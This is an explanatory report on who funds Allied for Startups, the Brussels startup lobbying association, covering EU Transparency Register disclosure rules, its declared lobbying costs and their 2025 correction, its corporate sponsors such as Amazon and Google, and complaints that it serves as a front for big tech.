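# Who funds Allied for Startups: corporate supporters and EU lobbying declarations

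## What Allied for Startups is and what EU rules require it to disclose

Allied for Startups is a Brussels-based association that lobbies the European Union on behalf of young technology companies. Its members are more than 40 national and regional startup associations, rather than individual startups. It follows most of the EU's digital lawmaking, and an archived data card, LobbyFacts' *Allied for Startups asbl (AFS)*, lists artificial intelligence, copyright, privacy, online platforms and taxation among its subjects. Large technology companies also give it money. Two campaign groups that investigate corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Cologne, call it a front group for those companies, meaning a body that claims to speak for one group while serving funders it discloses little about. The association rejects the label. How well outsiders can check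 either account depends a good deal on what the association must publish about its funding.

### Origins and legal form

Allied for Startups traces its origins to 2013, when its founder, Melissa Blaustein, was working in Paris. There she met Marie Ekeland, Simon Schaefer, Michael McGeary and Gianmarco Carnovale, who had all attended a startup policy event in London. Membership grew from 14 organisations to more than 40 over the following decade, and Blaustein stepped down after ten years. McGeary was chief executive until the summer of 2024. Serena Borbotti-Frison, who had previously run a French association supporting activists and progressive elected officials, became Director-General on 1 July 2024 (Allied for Startups, 2024). She is listed under the same title in the European Innovation Council's *Serena Borbotti-Frison* speaker profile for its 2026 summit.

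The group joined the EU's lobby register on 1 September 2015, some months before it became a Belgian legal entity. Companyweb's *Information about Allied For Startups*, an entry in a Belgian company database, says the group was founded as an *association sans but lucratif* (ASBL, a Belgian non-profit association) on 29 March 2016. ECOOM's *Allied for Startups*, an entry in a university-hosted registry, gives the same date. The EU register's present rules, at least, allow informal networks to join. Companyweb shows no financial statements filed by the association. Annual accounts are the usual source for an organisation's income, so the EU register is more important without them.

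### Who belongs and who votes

Allied for Startups' *Community* page has four headings: Members, Friends of AFS, Partners and Affiliations. Under the current terms, membership is for organisations that represent and support startups at national level. Individuals and smaller organisations can become a "Friend" without the commitments of membership.

An older page, Allied for Startups' *Membership*, is more exact about voting. A full member had to be a non-profit startup organisation, free of government affiliation, with a clear mandate from startups. Full members alone voted each year on the policy priorities and the mandate, and they alone stood for and elected the board. Below them came affiliate members, a class open to regional and sector bodies, government-funded organisations and for-profit organisations. The board admitted these by a two-thirds majority. They could support the group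 and join in its activities, but they had no vote. (Readers should not assume that "Affiliations" on the present page means the same thing.)

Under Allied for Startups' rules, companies cannot vote on what it lobbies for. This counts in the association's favour, but it does not settle the dispute over whether it is a front group, because a group can follow its voting rules and still depend on money from non-voting companies to pay the people who write its position papers.

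"Partner" is the loosest of the four words. In March 2026, Allied for Startups announced a partnership with imec.istart, a startup accelerator, on its news page, *Startup Ecosystem*. Large companies can be partners too. The food-delivery firm Delivery Hero undertook to "support" the group's advocacy, according to yumda's *Delivery Hero partners with Allied for Startups to strengthen Europe’s technology landscape*. It is unclear from the word "support" alone whether this includes money. "Corporate supporter" is therefore the safer term for a company that gives Allied for Startups money without being a member association, whatever the group calls it.

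### How the Transparency Register works

The Transparency Register is a public database in which organisations that try to influence EU policy describe themselves. The European Parliament and the Commission opened it jointly in 2011. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, became a full partner through the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), whose rules have applied since 1 July 2021. The secretaries-general of the three institutions form a management board, which sets priorities and hears appeals. The Register secretariat, a small joint office under the heads of the three institutions' transparency units, handles daily work.

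Registration is formally voluntary. The institutions get around this by making it a condition of access, and Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), in *Transparency in European Public Affairs*, a presentation by three officials who work on the register, set out what an unregistered lobbyist cannot do:

- At the Commission, meet commissioners, members of their private offices or staff in management posts.
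- At the Parliament, hold an access pass, speak at or co-organise events on the premises, take part in intergroups (cross-party groupings of members around a theme), or meet the administration's managers.
- At the Council, meet the secretary-general or directors-general, attend thematic briefings or speak at public events.

The main exception is Members of the European Parliament, who must publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists but are only advised to meet registered ones. In *Who really has the EU’s ear?*, an analysis for Transparency International EU, Kergueno (2026) counts this among the remaining "severe loopholes". Even so, Allied for Startups could hardly work as it does without registering. In September 2025 it became an official partner of a Parliament intergroup on investment, as Allied for Startups (2025) announced, and only registered organisations may take part in intergroups.

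An applicant to the EU Transparency Register fills in a form with 15 headings. According to the register's *Guidelines*, the applicant gives its name, legal form and address, the people responsible, its goals, the EU laws and policies it is trying to influence, and the number of people who work on them. It also lists its members and the bodies it belongs to, and provides financial data. The EU institutions supply other details automatically, including meetings with senior Commission officials. Every registrant must renew its entry once a year. If it doesn't, the system suspends the entry and deletes it 15 working days later.

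The secretariat screens each new application before publishing it and rechecks some existing entries. Navarro and colleagues report that in 2024 it checked 3,536 applications and 4,441 existing registrations. By mid-November 2025 the balance had shifted to more than 6,000 checks on applications and just over 1,800 on existing entries. Much of the shift is due to new arrivals. Kergueno counts 4,112 organisations that joined in 2025, and 17,269 on the register by late April 2026. The shift probably means less routine scrutiny for an organisation that has been on the register since 2015.

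Registrants are responsible for the accuracy of their own entries. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a training presentation for journalists, warns that everything in the register is self-declared apart from Parliament passes and Commission meetings, and that sanctions are weak. Corporate Europe Observatory files complaints itself, so it is not neutral, but the procedure in the Official Journal of the European Union partly supports its view. Anyone may complain within a year of an alleged breach of the register's code of conduct, with evidence that makes a breach reasonably probable. The registrant then has 20 working days to answer. If the complaint is mainly about inaccurate or incomplete information and the registrant corrects it within those 20 days, the secretariat closes the case without a sanction and the registrant stays on the register. Registrants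 that refuse can be removed and banned for up to two years, and the sanction can be published.

Much of what outsiders know about past entries comes from LobbyFacts, a website run jointly by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. It copies the official register daily, makes the data easier to search, and holds records going back to 2012. Although the two groups are Allied for Startups' chief critics, the figures in their archive are the ones the association itself submitted, and anyone who distrusts the copy can find earlier declarations on the EU's open data portal.

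### Three types of registrant

Under heading 8 of the form, a registrant states whose interests it represents, choosing from three answers that the agreement recognises. This choice determines how much it reveals about its money.

| Interests represented | Typical registrants | Financial figures required | Names of those who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, or its members' | Companies, trade and business associations, trade unions | Yearly cost of lobbying the EU, as a range | Not required |
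| Its clients' | Consultancies, law firms | Lobbying revenue from each client, as a range | Every client |
| Non-commercial | NGOs, think tanks, universities, religious bodies | Total budget as an exact sum, with main sources by category | Contributors above two thresholds |

All three must also declare the amount and source of any EU grants towards their operating costs. Registrants in the first row must also name any consultancies they hire to lobby for them and give the cost of each as a range.

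The ranges are coarse. The lowest is "below €10,000", and three more cover spending up to €99,999. They then rise in steps of €100,000 up to €1 million and widen further above that, with a top range of €10 million or more. An organisation in the €100,000 to €199,999 range could almost double its spending without its entry changing.

Non-commercial registrants must name any contributor whose contributions in the same year total more than both €10,000 and 10% of the registrant's total budget. The €10,000 threshold is the higher of the two for budgets below €100,000, and the 10% threshold is higher for budgets above that. The EU Transparency Register guidelines give the example of an organisation with a budget of €100,000, which must name the giver of a €15,000 contribution, while one with a budget of €1 million does not have to.

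### Where Allied for Startups falls

Allied for Startups could argue that it belongs in the non-commercial row. It is a non-profit, its voting members have had to be non-profits, and its archived LobbyFacts card lists advancing education and science among its goals. The guidelines also treat a body as non-commercial if at least half its members work mainly in a "non-commercial, non-business or non-profit-making" field and its main purpose is to advance public-interest causes.

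The same guidelines fairly clearly rule out this reading. A group's legal form does not determine its type, and the first type expressly covers groups whose members are "associations or entities that themselves represent profit-making entities", which describes Allied for Startups. One of its member associations, the German Startup Association, had 1,034 members of its own in July 2024, all but 19 of them companies or other organisations, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). Startups are businesses, even if they are small and many lose money, so a federation of their associations represents commercial interests.

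There is some evidence that the association registers on this basis. A post shared by LobbyControl (2025) reported that, after a complaint, the register had made Allied for Startups correct a "lobby budget" it had understated for years. That wording fits the first type of registrant, the only type that has had to estimate its own lobbying costs since the 2021 rules took effect. An older cost range on the LobbyFacts card doesn't show which type the association is, because it covers 2020, when NGOs also had to declare lobbying costs. A label such as "non-governmental organisation" in the register wouldn't show this either, because registrants choose it separately, under heading 13, and it doesn't affect their financial duties.

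Allied for Startups therefore does not have to publish its total income, how much of it comes from companies, or how much any corporate supporter gives. A small charity with one €15,000 donor can face stricter disclosure rules than a business association funded largely by companies.

Funders may also appear under heading 12 of the form, on membership and affiliation. The EU Transparency Register guidelines tell registrants to disclose relationships there that are likely to involve coordinated lobbying, and mention sponsorship as one possible reason for such coordination. This is weaker than the 10% rule because the agreement's own list of required information covers members and affiliated bodies but not sponsors, and each registrant has to judge which relationships are relevant. A company on the register should also list the organisations it sponsors or contributes to as part of its lobbying,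 so its entry may show a link to Allied for Startups that is missing from the association's entry. The form does not require the amount of the payment in either entry.

A hypothetical example shows how much the figures can differ. Suppose an association has an income of €500,000. Two companies give €150,000 each, four more give €40,000 each, and the member associations pay €40,000 between them. The association spends €180,000 on influencing the EU and the rest on events, research and work outside Europe. If it represents commercial interests, it declares only its lobbying costs, as a range of €100,000 to €199,999. If it were a non-commercial body, it would declare a budget of €500,000 and name the two companies that gave €150,000 each. The four that gave €40,000 each would not have to be named, because each gave less than a tenth of the budget.

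If one of the €150,000 payments became public and a journalist compared it with the only figure in the register, the company would seem to supply between 75% and 150% of the association's money, although its true share is 30%.

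## Lobbying costs, staff and meetings declared in the Transparency Register

The archived LobbyFacts card for Allied for Startups (registration number 634665118544-37) covers one financial year, 2020. The association declared lobbying costs of €100,000 to €199,999 for that year. It had four lobbyists, equivalent to three full-time staff, and held four passes to the European Parliament. The card also records nine meetings with the European Commission.

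LobbyFacts stopped updating this card in September 2021, when the register changed its format. The card has no costs for any other year, so it cannot show whether the association's spending rose or fell. It also warns both that the costs are too low and that they are too high. Readers can ignore both warnings, since they contradict each other and the first concerns organisations that declare less than €10,000.

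The nine meetings are probably a running total rather than the count for 2020, because LobbyFacts usually counts Commission meetings from 2014 onwards. If so, Allied for Startups averaged about 1.5 meetings a year from when it joined the register in September 2015 until the card was frozen.

### Was the 2020 figure plausible?

A budget of €100,000 to €199,999 for three full-time lobbyists is about €33,000 to €67,000 each, which has to cover salaries, employers' social charges and a share of the rent on a Brussels office. This is tight but possible, particularly in a pandemic year with little travel and few events.

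LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with Corporate Europe Observatory, lists several companies and trade associations whose declared costs the two groups find doubtful, along with the number of lobbyists each declares. For a rough comparison, the last column below divides each organisation's declared costs by its declared number of lobbyists.

| Registrant | Declared yearly lobbying costs | Full-time-equivalent lobbyists | Cost per lobbyist |
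|---|---|---|---|
| Allied for Startups (2020) | €100,000–199,999 | 3 | €33,000–67,000 |
| KLM (airline) | €100,000–199,999 | 3 | €33,000–67,000 |
| Leonardo (arms manufacturer) | €300,000–399,999 | 7 | €43,000–57,000 |
| Danone (food company) | €50,000–99,999 | at least 2.5 | at most €20,000–40,000 |
| European Biogas Association | €50,000–99,999 | 12 | €4,000–8,000 |
| Aerospace, Security and Defence Industries Association of Europe | €300,000–399,999 | 2.25 | €133,000–178,000 |

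KLM declares the same cost range and number of lobbyists as Allied for Startups did, and the two campaign groups say that KLM's figure "seems too low". By their standard, Allied for Startups' 2020 entry was open to the same doubt. But the other five entries are in the table because campaigners already suspected them, so the comparison doesn't show what a typical registrant declares. KLM also belongs to several trade associations, whose fees could add to its costs. The 2020 figures are therefore a reason to ask questions, but they don't prove that Allied for Startups declared too little.

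### The 2025 correction

On 10 October 2025, LobbyControl (2025) shared a post about the association's corrected entry. The post names Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl as the complainants and says the association was "forced" to make the correction after under-reporting "for years".

The announcement doesn't give the figures before and after the correction, the date of the complaint or the way the two groups calculated the shortfall, and it doesn't quote the secretariat's reply. The size of the correction is therefore unknown. The association's current entry in the official register should show the new range, but even knowing both ranges wouldn't reveal the exact amount. A move from €100,000–199,999 to €200,000–299,999, for example, could mean that the association had left out anything from one euro to almost €200,000.

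The claim "for years" probably goes beyond what the secretariat decided. The EU Transparency Register has a one-year limit on complaints, and an entry gives costs only for the latest financial year, so the correction most likely concerned a single year, perhaps 2024. The complainants may still be right about earlier years, since the 2020 budget looks small, but they base that part of the claim on their own reading of the old entries.

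The word "forced" also needs some care. A prompt correction normally closes the case, so the secretariat does not have to decide whether the error was deliberate. A correction is still evidence that the old figure was wrong, but it is weaker evidence than a finding of concealment would be. Some registrants successfully defend their figures. Four of the 28 that the same two groups challenged in February 2025 confirmed that their information was correct.

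The register's definition of lobbying is broad and includes indirect work, such as research or events intended to influence EU policy. An association may also declare too little because it thinks of this work as education or a service to its members. LobbyControl suspects that many trade associations declare only a fraction of their real spending for this reason, citing CropLife, the European pesticide lobby, which attributes the "vast majority" of its budget to activities such as advising members and conducting scientific studies.

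On 28 March 2025, Allied for Startups listed a "policy hackathon" in its *Upcoming events*, at which participants pitched proposals for the EU's startup strategy. An accountant might file the cost under events, but the register's definition of lobbying would seem to cover it because the hackathon was meant to influence a Commission strategy. It is unclear whether the association left such costs out of its declaration, and there is too little in the announcement to tell whether any omission was careless or deliberate.

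The association has since publicly answered Corporate Europe Observatory about a different matter, a report on lobbying by social media companies. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which invites organisations to respond to criticism, asked the association about the report in February 2026. The reply from Allied for Startups (2026) defends its position on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. It does not mention the association's budget or the correction, but the invitation was about the social media report, so readers can infer little from the omission.

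Allied for Startups appears to have stayed on the register. Its *AFS Remarks EU Data Union Strategy*, a response to a Commission plan of November 2025 to make more data available for AI and other uses, has the same registration number printed on it.

### Corrections by other registrants

Corrections of this kind are common. In February 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl challenged 28 entries they thought were too low or too high. The secretariat replied by July. Of the 28 registrants, 17 updated their figures, seven were removed from the register and four confirmed their original figures, according to The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*.

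Nine corporate lobbies raised their figures. The campaigners estimate that the food company Nestlé added €850,000 and the fertiliser maker Yara €600,000, together more than half of the €2.45 million added. Several others, including Unilever, Oracle and the European Round Table for Industry, had under-reported by smaller amounts, mostly around €100,000 each. None of the companies that raised their figures paid a penalty. If Allied for Startups also corrected its entry without a penalty, it received the same treatment as far larger organisations.

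Most of the money in these corrections came from over-reporting. Of the €47.7 million in changes, €23.1 million was reductions and €22.2 million was spending declared by registrants that the secretariat removed. One of them, a Belgian body called Charleroi Entreprendre that supports local businesses, had declared up to €2 million despite having no Parliament passes or registered meetings. Errors on this scale suggest that many registrants misunderstand the form or fill it in carelessly, so a wrong figure is weak evidence that a registrant meant to hide something.

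Amazon also corrected its declared lobbying spending for 2023, raising it from €2.75 million to €5 million after a complaint by the same two groups and the Dutch research organisation SOMO (Kroet, 2024, *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M*).

Campaigners prompted all of these corrections. In September 2022, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Complaint to EU lobby transparency register* (2022) had already reported hundreds of implausible entries at once. The secretariat replied within weeks, but the same kinds of error remained in 2025. A system that relies this heavily on complaints will tend to catch organisations that campaigners are already watching. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were watching Allied for Startups because they regard it as a front group, so its correction doesn't show that its entry was less accurate than those of other associations of its size.

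The secretariat can suspend registrants as well as ask them for corrections. It suspended MCC Brussels, a think tank linked to Viktor Orbán, after a complaint in 2025 that the think tank had failed to disclose the size of its budget and its funding sources, according to The Brussels Times' *Orbán-linked Brussels think tank loses access to EU institutions*. By contrast, a complaint about a business association's lobbying costs can lead to a more accurate cost range without revealing who funds the association.

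### Meetings with commissioners and MEPs

Recent meeting counts are not comparable with the nine on the archived card, because the Commission extended its rules on disclosing meetings at the start of 2025. The rules previously covered about 400 senior officials, chiefly commissioners, their private offices and directors-general. They now cover about 1,500 officials, including managers below the top level, such as heads of unit. Allied for Startups could therefore show a much higher total today without having lobbied more. A fair comparison would count only meetings with officials whom the older rules covered.

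The association also publishes accounts of its own events. They show regular contact with commissioners since early 2025:

- On 17 February 2025 its Director-General, Serena Borbotti-Frison, attended the first meeting of the European Startup and Scale-up Forum, which the Commission set up to collect ideas for its startup strategy. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for startups, research and innovation, took part, as did Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president in charge of technology policy, Allied for Startups (2025) reported.
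- On 25 April 2025 Zaharieva hosted the forum's second meeting. The European Commission (2025) lists it as a three-hour session at its Brussels headquarters with founders, investors and others. Allied for Startups (2025) sent its president, its head of policy and a board member, and gives the topics as access to finance, regulatory barriers and expansion into new markets.
- On 12 November 2025 the association met Virkkunen in Lisbon to discuss European competitiveness and sovereignty. Two national groups, the Dutch Startup Association and Startup Portugal, joined the meeting, according to Allied for Startups (2025).
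- In March 2026 Borbotti-Frison took part in a discussion of venture capital funds hosted by Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services. Allied for Startups (2026) gives 14 March as the date on a page dated 25 March. The 14th was a Saturday, so it may be a slip.

Zaharieva also joined a private lunch with the association and the investment firm EQT at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. They discussed the Scaleup Europe Fund, a planned source of capital for growing companies, according to Allied for Startups' *AFS Private Lunch with Commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva and EQT Group at VivaTech*.

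The association had a better opportunity to make its case in Lisbon, where an executive vice-president met three startup groups, than at the forums, where it was one of many participants. The Commission may not log a gathering as large as the forums as a meeting with each organisation present, so the association's list of events is a poor substitute for the official count of meetings, and neither measures the association's influence.

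Contact with Members of the European Parliament is harder to trace. On 9 November 2025, the association's president, Simon Schaefer, shared a panel on competitiveness with João Cotrim de Figueiredo, a Portuguese member of the liberal Renew Europe group. Startup Guide and The App Association hosted the event in Lisbon (Allied for Startups, 2025). Members have to publish their scheduled lobbying meetings, but a public panel is not one.

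Allied for Startups doesn't describe AI as the main topic of any of these meetings, though it could easily have come up with Virkkunen, whose responsibilities include digital rules. The association's work on AI is more visible in its papers and panel appearances. On 20 November 2025, its head of policy discussed how to help European AI startups compete, alongside a startup founder, a consultant and a Google manager responsible for EU AI policy (Allied for Startups, 2025). On 22 April 2026, the association took part in a roundtable on AI and productivity organised by Think Tank EUROPA, according to Allied for Startups' *The latest events*. It also responded in writing to the Commission's proposals to simplify EU rules on AI, data and cybersecurity. *AFS' Position on the Digital and AI Omnibus Proposals* welcomes them as "a step in the right direction" and asks for clear and proportionate obligations.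 Papers and panels take staff time and can influence legislation, but a count of Commission meetings doesn't include them.

Larger lobby groups have much more access to the Commission. LobbyControl counts around 600 high-level Commission meetings since 2014 for BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation. Euronews (2025) reports that BusinessEurope and the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association each had 29 in the early months of the present Commission. That is about three times as many as Allied for Startups had held in total by September 2021, although the wider disclosure rules may account for some of the difference.

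### The association's budget beside the industry's

The digital industry declared annual EU lobbying costs of €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021. The totals come from a study of the register by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Any errors in the companies' declarations carry over into these totals.

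The costs that Allied for Startups declared for 2020 were between 0.1% and 0.2% of the industry's total for 2021, the closest year available. The correction is unlikely to have changed this share much. Even if it had raised the association's costs to €1 million, they would be less than 1% of the industry's total for 2025. Amazon now declares €9 million a year, at least 45 times what the association declared for 2020.

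Allied for Startups has a small budget, so it accounts for only a minor part of the industry's lobbying, but a modest payment could matter a great deal to it. A contribution of €50,000 would be about 0.5% of Amazon's declared lobbying costs, but it would have covered between a quarter and a half of the EU lobbying costs that Allied for Startups declared for 2020.

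## Corporate supporters and their share of the funding

The clearest evidence of which companies pay Allied for Startups is a February 2023 Guardian report that the association had a business council of 14 corporate sponsors, including Amazon and Google. Because sponsors pay, sponsorship is stronger evidence of funding than a partnership or a shared event. But the report is almost four years old, and a seat on the council doesn't show how much a company gave.

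Big tech (Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft) can have held at most five of the 14 seats on the council of sponsors, so at least nine went to other companies. Some of those may have been large platforms that wanted much the same from EU law. Still, the council is better evidence of corporate funding in general than of funding from big tech companies other than Amazon and Google.

### Other companies linked to the association

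The evidence that Microsoft, Meta and Apple support Allied for Startups is weaker. At the start of a new term, probably the one that began in July 2024, LobbyControl wrote a briefing to warn Members of the European Parliament about associations that it believes big tech funds. The briefing puts "US Big Tech in general" beside Allied for Startups. That phrase could cover all five companies, but it doesn't identify any of them, and a campaign group's briefing is not a disclosure by a funder, so it doesn't confirm Microsoft, Meta or Apple as supporters.

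Payment is also unclear in the partnerships with Delivery Hero and imec.istart, which are outside big tech. The headline of the imec.istart announcement in Allied for Startups' *The latest news* is about deep-tech innovation and doesn't mention money.

| Company | What is on record | Source and date | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Seat on the sponsoring business council | The Guardian, February 2023 | Yes, for 2023 |
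| Google | Seat on the sponsoring business council | The Guardian, February 2023 | Yes, for 2023 |
| Microsoft, Meta, Apple | At most, a reference to "US Big Tech in general" | LobbyControl, probably 2024 | Weak |
| Delivery Hero | Partnership to support advocacy | yumda, date unclear | Unclear |
| imec.istart | Partnership | Allied for Startups, 31 March 2026 | None |

Only imec.istart has a clear joining date. It is unclear which of the 14 council members still pay, or whether any have left. Allied for Startups' current page about its network, *The Power of our Community*, has no heading for a business council, but the association may now call its sponsors "partners".

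Shared events, such as the panel with a Google manager or the private lunch with EQT, are poor evidence of funding, because a company can take part without paying the association.

### What the companies declare

If a company lists the association in its own register entry, this is good evidence of a link, since a company has little reason to invent one.

LobbyControl's *lobby network top 20* lists the 236 affiliations that 20 top companies declared in the register. Allied for Startups is among these affiliations, so at least one of the 20 companies declared a link to it. Companies could not be full members under the association's older rules, so the link may well have involved sponsorship. LobbyControl pools the names, so the list doesn't show which company declared which affiliation.

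The list is also undated, but it includes the Coalition for Open Digital Ecosystems, an industry group that Google, Meta and others launched in late 2023, so it is probably no older than that. If so, at least one large company was still declaring a link to Allied for Startups several months after The Guardian's report.

A company's register entry proves much less when it doesn't mention the association. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Digital Lobby* (2020) compared technology companies' entries with those of think tanks they supported. Microsoft listed memberships in the European Centre for International Political Economy and the Centre for European Reform, but neither think tank listed any members in its own entry. Apple appeared on the Centre for European Reform's public donor list but left the think tank out of its register entry. An Apple entry that didn't mention Allied for Startups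 would therefore be weak evidence that Apple doesn't fund it.

Companies can also get their spending wrong, as Amazon did for 2023. The register's secretariat confirmed Amazon's correction in a letter seen by Euronews.

Google voluntarily publishes a yearly list of the trade associations and other groups that receive the largest contributions from its US public policy team (Google, 2025). The list does not cover contributions from Google's European offices, so an association in Brussels could receive money from them without appearing on it.

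### Accounts, fees and grants

Neither Allied for Startups' total income nor the amount it receives from companies appears to be public. An outsider would need both figures to calculate the companies' share.

Allied for Startups does not seem to publish an annual report that gives its income. Its account of its own history, *Shaping policy, empowering innovation*, doesn't mention who paid for its growth. It doesn't advertise its membership fees either. *Encouraging Collaboration, Fueling Innovation* offers members exclusive research, events and contact with policymakers, but gives no prices. There is also no public price for corporate support, so it is impossible to tell whether all sponsors pay the same amount or Amazon and Google pay more than smaller companies.

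Belgian company data fill none of these gaps. Companyweb lists no turnover or financial statements for the association. The association may still keep accounts, because small Belgian non-profits can file simplified accounts with a court registry instead of the central bank. Companyweb also lists the association as liable for VAT, so it may sell services, perhaps including sponsorship packages. The listing doesn't show what those services are.

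EU grants are another possible source of income. ECOOM lists the association's EU Participant Identification Code, the number organisations use to apply for EU funding. Having a code doesn't mean that the association has applied for a grant or received one. The current register entry should be more useful, since it has to include any operating grant. The Commission also publishes the names of organisations it funds directly.

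### What the declared costs can show

LobbyControl didn't give the corrected range, so the only figure available for a calculation is the €100,000 to €199,999 in lobbying costs that LobbyFacts records for 2020.

Suppose that either the member associations or the business council had paid all of the 2020 costs in equal parts:

| Who pays | Number of payers | Each pays |
|---|---|---|
| Member associations | 40 | €2,500–5,000 |
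| Companies on the business council | 14 | €7,100–14,300 |

Either group could have paid this, so the range doesn't show how they split it. Large companies could afford their part more easily. A big national association could afford €5,000 a year, but a small one with a few volunteers might not. Companies are therefore somewhat more likely to have paid the larger part, but this relies on a guess about what each side could afford.

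In practice, both groups may pay, and very different splits would produce the same entry in the register. If 40 associations paid €500 each and 14 companies paid €10,000 each, the companies would supply 87.5% of the €160,000 total. If the associations paid €3,000 each and the companies €2,500 each, the companies would supply about 23% of the €155,000 total.

The associations make up 40 of the 54 payers in both cases, or about three-quarters. An association can therefore have a large majority of members who represent startups and still get most of its money from companies, so the number of such members doesn't show that it is financially independent.

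Even if companies supply most of the funding, big tech companies may not. In the example where companies supply 87.5%, Amazon and Google together would provide 12.5% of the total, and all five big tech companies, if they had seats, would provide about 31%. The five could reach half only by paying more than the other sponsors. That is plausible for companies of their size, but there is no public evidence of it.

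These sums also combine lobbying costs from 2020 with The Guardian's 2023 description of the council, and the association may have had fewer than 40 members in either year. More importantly, Allied for Startups' income could have been much higher than its spending on EU lobbying.

The companies' declared lobbying costs do not show how much they paid Allied for Startups. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy et al., 2021) puts Google's costs at €5.75 million a year. A payment of €14,300 would have been about 0.25% of that, usually too little to move the company into a different cost range. The same payment could take up much more of a smaller sponsor's lobbying budget. Three-quarters of the companies in the study declared less than €200,000, and €14,300 is at least 7% of a budget that size.

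### What a member association discloses

The German Startup Association, which belongs to Allied for Startups, publishes far more about its money. Germany's federal lobby register asks for income as well as lobbying costs, in ranges only €10,000 wide. The association's entries in the Bundestag register for 2024 and the Bundestag register for 2025 give these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
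| Membership fees | €660,001–670,000 | €1,130,001–1,140,000 |
| Donations | €0 | €0 |
| Public grants | None above €10,000 | €80,001–90,000 |
| Lobbying costs | €160,001–170,000 | €170,001–180,000 |

The 2025 grant came from the federal budget and paid for a study of German startups. The association attaches its annual accounts to each entry.

Allied for Startups' fee income rose by about 70% in a year. It may have gained members or raised its fees, but the entries don't show which, because both give the same membership count, from July 2024.

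Lobbying costs are a poor predictor of income. The German association's lobbying costs were about a quarter of its fee income in 2024 but only about 15% in 2025. If Allied for Startups spent €150,000 on lobbying, the 2024 ratio would imply fee income of about €600,000, and the 2025 ratio nearly €1 million. Its actual income is probably lower than both estimates, because lobbying is a larger part of its work than of the German association's.

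The German entries give much less information about corporate backers, listing total membership fees but not the members who paid them. The zero for donations can also be misleading, because companies can pay as members or through what the association calls "economic activity", its second-largest source of income. That category could include event sponsorship, but the entry gives no sum for it.

Google itself disclosed its membership in the German Startup Association. In a letter to LobbyControl, Google (2020) listed the association among the memberships managed by its team in Germany. Google's German subsidiary also listed it in its original Bundestag entry (Bundestag, 2022), and in June 2026 it was still one of the 29 memberships in that company's entry. Google appears to have remained a member throughout, although disclosures from three dates can't rule out a gap.

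Some of the money that member associations pay to Allied for Startups may therefore come from big tech, though probably very little. If Google paid the German association ten times the average fee, it would supply about 1% of the association's fee income, and only part of that could go to Allied for Startups. The German association lists Allied for Startups among the seven organisations it belongs to, but doesn't give the fee it pays to any of them.

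Google's membership also doesn't seem to decide what the German association lobbies for. In December 2024 the association asked the German government to support adding cloud services and large language models to the services covered by the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms. Google sells both, so it would have had good reason to object. In June 2025 the association opposed any weakening of the act in trade talks with the United States. But it also opposes a digital tax, which would suit Google. These positions suggest that one membership fee among about a thousand doesn't buy control. We can't infer much from this about Allied for Startups, because a few sponsors may supply a much larger share of its budget.

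### The comparison with ACT

In July 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Lobby watchdogs file complaint against Apple front group* put Apple's share of the funding of another lobby group, ACT | The App Association, at more than 50%. ACT claims to represent app developers. Apple runs one of the two main app stores and charges developers for using it, so its interests can conflict with theirs.

Nobody appears to have published a similar figure for Allied for Startups. The structure that The Guardian described makes a single dominant funder less likely. If 14 companies paid equal amounts, each would provide about 7% of the council's money. To match Apple's share of ACT's funding, one company would have to pay more than the other 13 sponsors, the member associations and all other sources of income combined.

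Several companies together could provide most of Allied for Startups' money, but the association could probably survive losing one of its 14 sponsors, whereas ACT would lose more than half its funding if Apple left. Sponsors can have a lot of influence as a group when they want the same thing from a law, but the association has more room to choose its own position when they disagree.

The EU register could not have supplied the figure for ACT either. When Corporate Europe Observatory announced the complaint, LobbyControl campaigner Verena Leyendecker called for a rule requiring business associations to disclose their funding. Such a rule would also apply to Allied for Startups. If it covered both total income and the size of each large contribution, it could reveal the companies' share at the association's next annual renewal.

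## Complaints that it is a front for big tech, and its replies

On 13 October 2022 three Social Democratic Members of the European Parliament (MEPs), Paul Tang, René Repasi and Christel Schaldemose, filed complaints with the Transparency Register against eight companies and lobby groups, including Allied for Startups. L'Indipendente's *Google, Meta e Amazon accusate di fare lobby occulta nell'UE* (2022) reported that the MEPs alleged hidden lobbying during the negotiations on the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which sets rules for how online platforms handle content and advertising. Schaldemose had steered the Digital Services Act through the Parliament, so she had seen the lobbying at first hand but also had a stake in the dispute.

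### What the MEPs alleged

Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying*, which relies on documents seen by Politico, lists the eight targets:

- Google, Meta and Amazon.
- Two large industry groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and IAB Europe, which represents online advertising.
- Allied for Startups, SME Connect and the Connected Commerce Council, which present themselves as voices of smaller companies.

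The MEPs alleged that the big companies gave money and instructions to the smaller companies' groups, which then "pretended to be the official representatives of SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises) without disclosing the connection. The register's code of conduct requires registrants to say which clients or members they represent, so this would probably be a breach if true. The MEPs wanted the EU institutions to shut out representatives of all eight if the secretariat upheld the complaints.

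Big tech's funding of Allied for Startups is not much in doubt, since Google and Amazon both sat on its business council. The claim that companies tell the group what to say is more serious but has much less evidence. Techzine's account doesn't include an example of this.

The most specific accusation concerned another body, "Targeting Startups". The MEPs said that CCIA and IAB Europe had approached lawmakers on behalf of this group, which was not on the register. Tang called this "foul play". His remark was not about Allied for Startups, which was registered at the time.

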